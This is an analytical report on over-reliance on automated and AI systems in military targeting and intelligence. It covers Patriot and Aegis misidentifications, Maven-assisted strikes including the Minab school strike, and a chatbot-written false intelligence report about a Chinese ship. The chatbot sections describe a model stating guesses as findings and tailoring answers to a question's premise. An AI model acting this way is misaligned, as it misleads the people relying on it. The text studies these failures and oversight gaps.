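Hawley's 2007 report says the Army knew before the war, from a series of operational tests, that Patriot misclassified tracks. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and training and procedures did not reflect the test results, so crews could still believe that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. The Army assumed that operators would make up for the errors but never tested whether they could.

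After 1991 the Army shortened training for Patriot crews and reduced their experience, and it tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Its own inquiry criticised the training as "rote drills". Crews practised procedures until they could perform them smoothly, and the Army took this as proof that they were ready for combat. The general who asked for Hawley's review described a crew's work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". According to Hawley, Patriot's culture emphasised "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".

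Hawley had warned the Army eleven years before the shootdowns, so he is not a neutral witness. But the RAF board and the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reached the same conclusion about trust. The panel's summary also shows why the Army valued the automation. Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Eight engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage.

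US Patriot batteries made 11 engagements, and two of them (18%) were wrong. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so there was only about one wrong engagement per 20,000 sorties. But with just nine real missiles to shoot at, Patriot could have kept wrong engagements down to 1% of the total only by making fewer than one per 450,000 sorties. This is the base-rate effect again, though the calculation is rough, because many sorties never came near a battery and the F/A-18 case began with a false track.

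A missing IFF reply was also weaker evidence of an enemy missile than crews had reason to think. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, but its public summary gives no failure rate. If only one friendly flight in 1,000 had failed to reply, that would have been 41 flights, compared with nine enemy missiles. Judged by the missing reply alone, a track would have been friendly 82% of the time. A matching flight profile made a missile more likely, but it was much weaker evidence when the criteria were broad enough to include an aircraft coming in to land.

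### How the Navy runs Aegis

An Aegis crew controls its automation by activating rules called doctrines. According to Kahn and colleagues, one doctrine sends IFF challenges to tracks in a chosen area, another labels tracks as friendly, unknown or hostile, and a third removes clutter such as weather from the display. The Auto SM doctrine corresponds to Patriot's semi-automatic mode, in which a person fires, and the Auto-Special doctrine corresponds to Patriot's automatic mode.

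An Aegis crew can activate the three identification doctrines separately or together, whereas in Hawley's account, Patriot's automatic mode was mostly all-or-none and gave operators few chances to influence an engagement. The CSET comparison does not specify who may activate each Aegis doctrine. This matters because in the F/A-18 case, the officer who gave the order had lost track of which mode the batteries were in.

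The Navy also uses more people to identify a track. Several qualified officers and sailors help, and they can do it manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. In a Patriot battery, two people in a van conducted the engagement. A Navy training manual from 1991 warned that IFF equipment might be faulty and told crews to send as many air units as possible to the contact. A Patriot crew trained this way might have been slower to fire at the Tornado.

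However, the same manual says that if time is short and the correct IFF response does not come, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". That is close to the reasoning that led to the loss of the Tornado. The manual also tells sailors to train until their actions become "almost second nature", which is hard to distinguish from the Patriot crew drills that the Army's inquiry criticised. It is therefore mixed evidence that the Navy taught scepticism. It also appeared three years after the Vincennes disaster, so it cannot show how that ship's crew had been trained.

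### The Vincennes

In 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War, the cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. Its crew was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark.

According to Kahn and colleagues, later analysis found that Aegis had worked correctly and had identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing. The crew reported a military aircraft descending, as an attacker might. Unlike the Patriot crews, the Vincennes crew would have made the right decision if they had relied on their system's output.

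"Algorithm aversion" fits this case only loosely, although Kahn and colleagues describe it as a bias against the automation. An operator must understand advice before rejecting it, and the crew of the Vincennes does not seem to have recognised what the data showed. They reported the opposite. People who expect an attack and are under great stress can misread a number they would read correctly in an exercise. Telling the crew to trust Aegis more would have done little good, because they may have believed that what they reported came from Aegis.

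The display may also have been partly to blame. A screen can show the correct altitude and still make it hard to tell, during combat, whether it is rising or falling. *Machine Failing* (2024) lists the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns among accidents to which flawed acquisition and software development contributed. On that view, an inquiry that clears the system and blames only the crew overlooks the role of the people who designed the parts of the system the crew used.

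### Does the organisation explain the difference?

Kahn and colleagues use Patriot and Aegis to argue that an organisation's rules and training shape how far its people rely on automation. Although the two systems can do very similar things, the Army's guidance, drills and success in 1991 taught crews to trust Patriot, while the Navy gave people a larger part in each decision and taught them that equipment fails. Patriot crews then acted on wrong classifications, and the crew of the Vincennes disregarded a correct one from Aegis. Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither approach removes the risk, and that a military has to choose rules that suit the technology and the task.

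The argument is plausible, but the cases differ in much more than training.

| | Patriot, 2003 | Vincennes, 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Main threat | Ballistic missiles, with very little time to respond | Iranian ships and aircraft |
| Other air traffic | 41,000 coalition sorties in 30 days | Civilian airliners |
| Scale | About 60 batteries over a month | One ship in one encounter |
| People | Two in a van, sometimes with poor links to others | A team on a cruiser |
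| System's classification | Wrong | Right |

The Army preferred automation partly because of Patriot's mission. In its 2002 guidance, it justified the automatic mode by the very short time available against ballistic missiles, a problem the Vincennes did not have. Crews can follow a wrong classification only if the system produces one, so the Patriot and Vincennes crews' opposite errors may partly reflect which system happened to be wrong (see the last row of the table). No one can compare error rates, because there is no count of how many tracks Aegis crews judged correctly.

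A more recent accident is a better test because it put an Aegis crew in a position much like that of the Patriot crews. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg was defending a carrier group in the Red Sea against missiles and drones from the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. It fired at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier. One missile hit its target after the crew had ejected, and the other passed one or two plane lengths behind the second aircraft.

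TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship mistook the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile. The ship's IFF had been failing intermittently, as had Link 16, the network ships and aircraft use to share their positions. The Washington Times (2025) adds that a new watch had just taken over and did not know about the IFF malfunction. The aircraft therefore appeared as unknown contacts, although "multiple data points" should have shown that they were friendly. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes investigators as saying that the crew acted on "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working. For almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire.

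The investigators put most of the blame on the commanding officer, but they also faulted people up and down the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). The CSET report associates this error with the Army and describes the Navy, which made it here, as biased towards the human. As in the Tornado case, the aircraft was coming in to land without working IFF, and the crew expected missiles.

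The Gettysburg case still partly supports Kahn and colleagues. The ship had spent only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown with the carrier group, and the Navy named the lack of joint training as a cause. But the Navy also found that the IFF software problem affected other ships, and it has spent over $55 million on correcting faults in Aegis. Training and procedures matter, but a service's general attitude to automation is a poor guide to which error its crews will make, because even a crew taught to be sceptical can trust a faulty system if nobody has told it about the fault.

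After 2003 the Army tried a battalion-level fire coordination centre, which Hawley compares to the combat information centre on an Aegis ship. In 2006 trials of the centre and new software, simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft were still far too common. The unit's training had gone badly, so the trials could not show how a well-prepared crew would have done. They do suggest that copying the Navy's layout was not enough to get its results.

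People also shoot at their own side without such systems. In the third Patriot incident of 2003, a US pilot attacked a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. In March 2026, three US F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that a Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible. Crews doing Patriot's job by hand would also have made mistakes and probably missed some of the nine ballistic missiles.

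### What applies to systems that learn from data

Some lessons apply however the software works. A crew needs to know the machine's state, including its mode and any failed inputs, and has to pass this on when the watch changes. An analyst starting a shift with an AI system likewise needs to know if a sensor is down or the model is new. Good performance at one task is also no evidence of good performance at another. Patriot's nine correct engagements were all of ballistic missiles, so they gave no reason to trust the system when it labelled a target an anti-radiation missile.

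Any system that treats missing data as a sign of hostility can wrongly identify something as a threat. Suppose targeting software rates a vehicle as more suspicious if it is not in a civilian register. If the register is incomplete, the software will flag ordinary drivers, and an analyst who tries to confirm the flag by consulting the same register will repeat the Patriot crew's mistake.

Other lessons apply less well to neural networks. The RAF board could examine Patriot's criteria, see that they were too broad for Iraq and recommend narrower ones. A neural network has no such list, so investigators would have to infer from its outputs what it had confused with a missile. Engineers can also predict fairly well what will change when they narrow a written rule, but not when they retrain a network.

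Hawley argues that operators need to understand how the automation reaches its decisions. Instructors could have taught Patriot crews that the system might mistake a descending aircraft without a working IFF for a missile, but instructors for a learned system often cannot state the rule it follows. Even if they show operators many of its past errors, the operators may still meet a kind of error that nobody has seen.

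Of all the features of these cases, the time limit applies least to other military uses of AI. A Patriot crew had about a minute to decide because a missile seemed to be coming at it. A team using AI to choose a building to strike usually has longer, unless its commanders set a short deadline.

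## AI-assisted targeting and the time left for checking

US forces struck more than 13,000 targets, about 340 a day, in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons. Officers supposedly reviewed every target before a strike. The protection this review gave depends on what the officers looked at and how long they had.

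### One target from database to strike

Suppose an intelligence database lists a building near a port as a storage site for anti-ship missiles. An analyst made the entry eight years ago, and the building has since become a food warehouse.

Maven takes in this entry along with radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a speech quoted by Klare that Maven replaces eight or nine separate systems. The shared map then shows the building as a missile store. Unless the map displays the age of each entry, the building looks the same as a store that a drone photographed yesterday.

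Since late 2024, when Anthropic's Claude became part of Maven, commanders have been able to generate target lists by type and rank them by strategic importance. Suppose an officer asks for a list of missile sites and a warehouse comes tenth. Its rank reflects how valuable a missile store would be and is no evidence that the warehouse is one, but a hurried officer may take a high rank as a sign that somebody has confirmed the target.

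The software then proposes a unit, a munition and a direction of attack. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that planners click and drag in a single program, which condenses hours or days of work into minutes. The target file now contains a lot of precise information, but nearly all of it is about how to hit the building.

In the 24 to 48 hours before a planned strike, reviewers look at the target again. If they notice an anomaly, they normally have the target checked further with computer vision software, which compares satellite images for changes. The comparison therefore happens only if a person is already suspicious, and a food warehouse can look much like a missile store from above.

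A lawyer and a commander then consider the strike. Summers (2026) explains in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that, in British doctrine, a legal adviser says whether the force could lawfully strike the target, and a policy adviser says whether it should. Both advisers will assume that the building holds missiles unless someone has found otherwise.

After the strike, Maven can process the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. A collapsed building counts as a success, so the reports can correct a mistake about the damage but not one about what the building was.

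| Step | Error in the example | Who could catch it | What they would have to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data in | The entry is eight years out of date | The analyst responsible for the entry | When anyone last confirmed the building's use, and how |
| Candidate target | The software copies the entry into a list | The officer who requested the list | Whether the candidate comes from a new detection or an old entry |
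| Recommendation | A high rank looks like confirmation | The strike planner | What the rank measures |
| Review | The reviewer checks the location but not the use | The reviewer | What the site looked like before, and what public sources show there now |
| Approval | Everyone assumes that somebody else has checked | The lawyer and the commander | Who checked the building's use, when, and with what evidence |
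| Strike and damage report | The report records a success | The analyst who assesses the damage | What was inside |

Vehicles and other targets that appear suddenly go through these steps much faster. In the Barisha raid, the ground commander called in the attack on the farm workers' vehicle while the raid was under way. The detector's error rates matter most for such targets, while the age of the data matters more for buildings on an old list. Albergotti reports that the military's AI currently helps mostly with unknown or moving targets.

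### How long a reviewer has

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* puts the number of targets that Maven and Claude suggested on the first day of the war at roughly 1,000. Suppose 20 reviewers each worked 12 hours on them. The time for each target would be

(20 reviewers × 12 hours × 60 minutes) / 1,000 targets ≈ 14 minutes

If two people had to review every target independently, each reviewer would have 7 minutes per target. At the later average of 340 targets a day, the same team would have about 42 minutes per target.

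The 14 minutes limit only the last recheck of planned targets, because analysts prepared those files earlier, sometimes over years. But a target that appeared that morning may get almost no other scrutiny.

Fourteen minutes is probably enough to compare a new image with an old one and search a public map, but not to resolve a doubt, which may require finding the analyst who made the entry or sending a drone. If reviewers have doubts about 50 of the 1,000 targets and spend two hours resolving each, they use 6,000 of the team's 14,400 minutes and leave under 9 minutes for each of the other targets. Raising a doubt therefore leaves colleagues with less time, which may discourage reviewers from doing it.

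A commander can add reviewers, strike fewer targets or start checking earlier. For planned targets, starting earlier is the easiest option. The United States and Israel chose the day the war began, and the same 20 reviewers, working for the 30 days before it, would have had about seven hours for each target. A shortage of time on the first day is therefore partly the result of decisions made in the weeks before.

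Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Klare quotes Nilza Amaral of the London think tank Chatham House, who also feared that approval could become "a mere formality" because people rely on the machine's output. The sum suggests that approval could also become a formality when there are too many targets for the staff, because even a sceptical reviewer can then do little more than confirm the coordinates.

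Reports about Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants, describe much shorter reviews. In April 2024 the magazine +972 quoted unnamed intelligence officers who said they had spent about 20 seconds on some targets, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. That check could catch an error only if the system had marked a woman. The officers also said a sample had shown that the system was wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants, described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

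Outsiders cannot settle this dispute, and Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin are among those who doubt the reports. If the officers' account is right, commanders who knew the 10% figure and approved the procedure had a fairly accurate view of the system and accepted its errors. Overestimation is therefore not the best description of what went wrong at the command level in that case.

### The school in Minab

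The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, part of Iran's armed forces. An Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the school had once belonged to the base. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an analysis of satellite images in which a wall separating the two appeared sometime between 2013 and 2016.

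On 28 February, American and Israeli strikes began across Iran at 9.45 a.m. local time. A resident of Minab told Amnesty International that school staff began asking parents at around 10 to collect their children. The provincial governor said the strike on the school came at 10.45. Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) includes both accounts and records that on 12 March eight UN experts called for an independent investigation.

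Sources differ on the death toll. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 people killed and 95 wounded by at least two missiles, which hit the school and a pharmacy next to it. It identified all 157 by name, and its *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* lists 123 children, none older than 13, and 34 adults, most of them school staff. NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) reports some 165 dead, Livingstone reports at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials, and Klare reports over 170. A count by name is usually the lowest because it leaves out people researchers could not identify.

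By late September the United States had not formally accepted responsibility, although Admiral Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, had testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that investigators began work in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. The Pentagon has not published the investigators' findings, so most of what is known about the cause comes from unnamed officials and satellite images.

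These sources broadly agree that the targeting data was out of date. NPR's images suggested a precision strike on the whole military complex, with the school still treated as part of it. On 11 March two people familiar with the matter told Reuters (2026) that the strike may have resulted from old data. The fullest account comes from a Los Angeles Times report, summarised by The Decoder. According to that report, an intelligence analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool that was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database.

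That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. Three sources told CNN that the military did not act on repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence before the strike, and that this contributed directly to it, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

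Accounts of AI's role are harder to reconcile. Albergotti's sources blamed people and said the compound was probably on a list the military had built up over decades. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive role, but points to growing signs that the military used Maven to acquire the target. Klare, however, describes a preliminary US Central Command assessment that the site had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision.

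These accounts may all be partly right. A site can stay in a database for years because of a human mistake and then appear on a list that software compiles from it. The software would then have passed on a human error rather than misidentified the site itself, though it would have done so faster, and perhaps in a more convincing form, than a person with a paper file.

### Old data, haste or misplaced trust

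One way to compare the possible causes is to ask what would have happened if a single thing had been different.

| Change | Would it have prevented the strike on the school? |
|---|---|
| The database lists a school | Almost certainly, because the military would have removed the site from the target list |
| Reviewers search public sources | Probably, because Iranian business listings included the school |
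| Reviewers have an hour for the site, but no instruction to look beyond the file | Doubtful, since earlier reviews did not correct the entry either |
| The same database, but no AI | Doubtful, unless a slower process had left the site off the first day's list |

Old data is the best-supported explanation, but it doesn't explain why so many people relied on the entry. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for it. Under American doctrine, target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the underlying intelligence, is optional. Nobody has said publicly whether Central Command used it for Minab.

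Haste in the final hours is a less convincing cause, because the building had not moved and the analyst's note was more than six years old. But a fast system can also add to the danger by letting a staff prepare more strikes. A staff that could prepare only 100 for the first day would have had to be more selective and could have examined each target for longer. Without the priority list, it is impossible to know whether the school would still have been among them.

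Overestimation of AI was the cause only if somebody believed that Maven had checked the entry, or that a target displayed on its map was current. The investigators' interviews might show this. The public accounts already fit a wider kind of overestimation, in which officers trusted the whole process, including an old database and checks they assumed others had made. The business listings were the kind of easily available contrary evidence that Jovchevski and colleagues require for automation bias, but their definition applies only if the reviewers were relying on a machine and had time to search.

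### The changes after Minab

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has also added more public information to the process and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

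These changes address a weakness in the earlier workflow, in which reviewers compared images only if they suspected a problem. How well the changes work depends on the error rates of the new checks, which the military has not published. Suppose 10 of 1,000 planned targets have become civilian sites, and the software has the same error rates as the hypothetical launcher detector. It would flag 9 of the 10 civilian sites and about 50 other targets. Most flags would be wrong, but 20 reviewers could spend about four hours on each.

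The tenth civilian site is among the 941 targets without a flag. If the reviewers spend all their time on the flagged targets, nobody looks at it. They may also take the missing flag as proof that somebody has checked the site, which would be an omission error caused by the safeguard. Reserving four minutes for every unflagged target would still leave three hours for each flagged one.

Maven also cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. An analyst who rejects a target in Maven must also get the underlying entry changed, or the site may return on the next list. That would repeat the failure of 2019, when the right information reached one system but not the other. People also have to examine the flags, and *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had cut key staff whose job was to protect civilians.

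### Somalia before and after Maven

Minab is a single case, but a larger set of strikes comes from Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven's object-recognition software in December 2017. Shabibi compared Airwars' records of alleged American strikes there in the two years before and the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the main figures, and the last row of the table is derived from them.

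| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The growth in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for about 19.

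The higher toll could also be due to chance alone. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and one in five of 153 is about 31. These shares differ by 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 11. The rise in the number of strikes is far too large to be due to chance.

Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and the administration loosened those rules. It also let officers further down the chain of command approve strikes, and the military came to use private contractors more. Each of these changes could have raised the number of strikes, the harm per strike or both, even without AI. Shabibi acknowledges other causes and notes that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, which makes AI's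 role in civilian harm almost impossible to establish.

The comparison therefore does not show that Maven increased civilian deaths, but it weakens any confident claim that Maven made strikes in Somalia safer. A large improvement would be hard to reconcile with these figures unless the other changes had hidden it. The Pentagon could test this better with its own records by comparing strikes with and without Maven in the same months, under the same rules and against similar targets.

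### The case for AI-assisted targeting

Officials defend these systems mainly by their speed and scale. Harper reports that Stanley credited Maven with helping the military strike its 13,000 targets in 38 days and called the result "magic on the battlefield". Choosing new targets quickly helps commanders because it gives an enemy less time to repair its losses, and it can save lives if forces destroy missiles before they are launched. But the number of targets struck doesn't measure accuracy. US forces would have hit 130 wrong sites if 1% of the 13,000 were mistakes, or 13 if 0.1% were.

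A better argument that AI can protect civilians is that software can search more material than people can. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake in Minab, because a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. A well-designed check could plausibly do this, but the argument is not evidence about Maven as the military used it in February, since nobody has shown that such a check took place.

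The evidence on how well AI finds targets is mixed. Maven has detected people and vehicles that human observers missed, although its recognition rates in earlier tests were well below those of human analysts. A Ukrainian drone developer told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because of camouflage. Finding more targets is also a different skill from recognising that a listed target is a school.

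Albergotti also compares military AI to self-driving cars, which can cause terrible accidents and still be safer than human drivers overall. With cars, researchers can divide crashes by miles driven. The equivalent for targeting would be civilian harm per strike, and total harm also depends on the number of strikes:

total harm = number of strikes × average harm per strike

If AI reduced the harm per strike by 30% but led a military to carry out 50% more strikes, total harm would rise by 5% (1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05). The military results might justify the extra strikes, but they would not show that AI had reduced harm. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The quoted statement included no figures for harm per strike or the number of strikes.

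A military could gather some of this evidence without waiting for a war. It could give 1,000 old target files, including 20 for sites known to have become schools, clinics or homes, to two teams of equal size, one with the software and one without, and allow both the same amount of time. Comparing how many of the 20 sites each team caught would show whether the software helps. Including a few civilian sites that the software misses would show whether its users still check for themselves.

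## Chatbots in intelligence and staff work

People had entered the outdated information about the site in Minab long before any AI system displayed it. In another incident from the same war, a chatbot produced the false information. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes the incident. In the spring, a report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Forces prepared to intercept the ship before officials found that the report was wrong.

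### What is known about the Chinese ship

Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) gives the fullest summary of CNN's account. An analyst at US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about the ship's manifest, the list of goods on board. The chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Officials called off the operation after they discovered the mistake, and the ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

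All of this comes from anonymous sources. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) includes a long extract from CNN's text that shows how many people vouched for each main claim.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The military planned to intercept the ship | Four anonymous sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two of the four |
| Military aircraft were in the air | One of those two and another source |
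| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |
| Comparable errors had happened before | CNN's sources, according to The Maritime Executive |
| What the cargo was, and which chatbot the analyst used | Unknown |

The claim about a war is therefore one person's judgement. Boarding the ship would certainly have angered China, but nobody can know how China would have responded.

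The Pentagon and the Pacific branch did not answer CNN's questions. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond either. The only official reply appears in the Daily Beast article *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* (Ornedo, 2026). A Defense Department official neither confirmed nor denied the story, saying that the department's policy is not to comment on specific intelligence reports or "alleged operational planning".

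Many other outlets covered the incident, but they relied on CNN, so their reports don't corroborate its account. Some also introduced mistakes. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, a special operations analyst discovered the problem, whereas CNN reported that the analyst caused it and officials discovered it. Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, quoted a Fudan University academic on the danger of putting speed before verification. The article appeared in China's state-run Global Times, but it is not a government statement and has no new facts about the ship.

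### How a chatbot gets such a question wrong

A language model builds its reply piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. Clark (2025), a statistician who had served as an intelligence officer in several special operations units, explained this process to counterterrorism specialists in *The Dangers of Overreliance* the summer before the incident. Many chatbots also search a database first and add the passages they find to the model's input. This usually makes answers more accurate, but the model still writes the sentences that connect the passages, and these can be wrong even if every passage is right.

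The real cargo is unknown, so suppose a manifest lists 40 vacuum pumps for a food company in Iran. Food companies use such pumps for freeze-drying, but uranium enrichment plants also use them. A chatbot could make several kinds of mistakes here.

A chatbot might falsely state that only enrichment plants buy a particular model of pump. The sentence would read as smoothly as a true one, because a chatbot's fluency does not depend on whether it has good information. A human colleague who was unsure might hesitate or promise to look it up.

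The chatbot might also guess without saying so. The manifest does not show what the pumps are for, so the model may assume that the food company is a front for the nuclear programme. Unless the answer includes words such as "assuming that the company is a front", the analyst may mistake the guess for a finding and not check it.

The wording of a question can lead a chatbot to a false answer. "Which nuclear components are on this ship?" presupposes that there are some, and language models tend to give answers that fit the user's premise, partly because their training rewards answers that people like. Suppose a chatbot asked this question reports a nuclear link in 95% of the shipments that have one and 60% of those that do not. A positive answer then multiplies the odds of a real link by only 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. If one such shipment in 1,000 has a link, the chance after a positive answer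 is still below 0.2%. A neutral question, such as "What are these goods normally used for?", might lead the chatbot to report a nuclear link in 80% of the real cases and 2% of the others. A positive answer would then multiply the odds by 40, but the chance of a real link would still be only about 4%.

Finally, a chatbot can blend sources without showing which claim came from which source. The description of the pumps might come from the manifest, the company's address from an intercepted call and the suspicion about its owner from an anonymous blog. When all three appear in one paragraph, the blog's claim looks as reliable as the information from the call.

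Nobody has publicly established which of these errors occurred in the real case, or what the analyst asked. The Maritime Executive calls it a hallucination, meaning output that the model made up. But the public account also fits a wrong guess about a real item with both civilian and military uses. Anyone could catch an invented item by checking the manifest, but only someone who knows about pumps could tell that a real item was harmless.

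### From an answer to a boarding party

The invented shipment also shows how a weak inference can turn into a firm statement.

| Stage | Wording | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest | 40 vacuum pumps for a food company | Nothing yet |
| Chatbot's answer | The pumps are probably for uranium enrichment | The ordinary uses of the pumps, and the guess about the company |
| Intelligence report | The ship is carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme | The word "probably", and the chatbot's part in the conclusion |
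| Briefing for the boarding party | Nuclear components are on board | The manifest and its date |

The analyst had the best chance of stopping this. An analyst who knew that a chatbot will usually answer even when the documents do not settle the question would have treated the answer as a lead and taken it to a specialist in nuclear equipment. The analyst could also have looked for the passage in the documents that supported each sentence, and treated any sentence without one as a guess, however plausible it sounded.

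Putting the finding into the standard format made it more persuasive without adding any evidence. Ynet points out that decision-makers are used to treating reports in this format as reliable. That habit made sense when a trained person had to write each report and probably had to look for a source for each part. With AI, anyone can produce the same format in seconds, so it no longer shows that somebody did this work. If the template has a field for confidence, a model may fill that in too, although nobody has assessed how reliable the finding is.

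Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a warning of an American missile launch to be false. Petrov knew that the warning came from a computer, but the report on the ship looked like any other, and the commanders who received it apparently believed that they were relying on an analyst.

Keating's description of the incident as a textbook case of automation bias may fit the analyst, who had information from the manifest and could perhaps have seen that it did not support the answer. It fits the commanders poorly, because they did not know they were relying on a machine. Like the officers in the Minab case, they may have overestimated the whole process and assumed that somebody had checked the claim.

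Rules could require a label, which would have told them that AI was involved. But a reader who sees the same label on every document will soon ignore it or doubt every document equally. It would have been more useful to know which piece of intelligence identified the cargo, and whether anyone besides the author had read it. A commander can ask for both without knowing whether the author used AI, and the answers would also expose a careless report written by a human.

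Officials caught the error when they looked more closely just before the operation, though Keating notes that CNN's account does not explain how. They probably checked because boarding a Chinese ship is a grave step. If so, the military cannot count on the same scrutiny for less dramatic reports. Officials are even less likely to catch the opposite mistake. If a chatbot had described real nuclear components as spare parts for a dairy, nobody would have sent aircraft or had a reason to reread the report.

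### How widely the military uses chatbots

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot portal, had almost 1.7 million users by 2 July 2026, about seven months after it opened (Kelley, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, 2026). An official gave the same total in September, so either few people joined over the summer or the official was repeating an old count.

Vincent reports that the portal's models are cleared for Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's highest level for storing and processing sensitive but unclassified data. Users may not give them secret material. The portal's ChatGPT lets people upload files, organise projects and set up custom versions for repeated tasks such as filling in travel forms.

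Given these limits, the analyst probably did not use GenAI.mil as permitted, because the chatbot in CNN's account drew on secret signals intelligence. Either the analyst had a tool on a classified network or somebody put secret material into a system not cleared for it. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy for rapid AI adoption calls for giving all 3 million personnel access to leading models "at all classification levels", The Jerusalem Post reports. Sources told CNN that AI tools and the standards for using them vary across the government.

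A chatbot's security clearance means that the system can protect data of a certain sensitivity. It has no bearing on whether the chatbot's answers are true, but an officer who sees that the Pentagon has approved a model for sensitive work may take this as a sign of accuracy. According to Ornedo, a former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are mostly "copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". If the official is right, a chatbot on a secret network will make the same kinds of error as one on a phone, though it may seem more trustworthy because of where it runs.

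A model restricted to unclassified work can still make errors with serious consequences. For example, an unclassified logistics plan can leave a unit without fuel if the model confuses litres with gallons.

### Why rarer errors can be harder to catch

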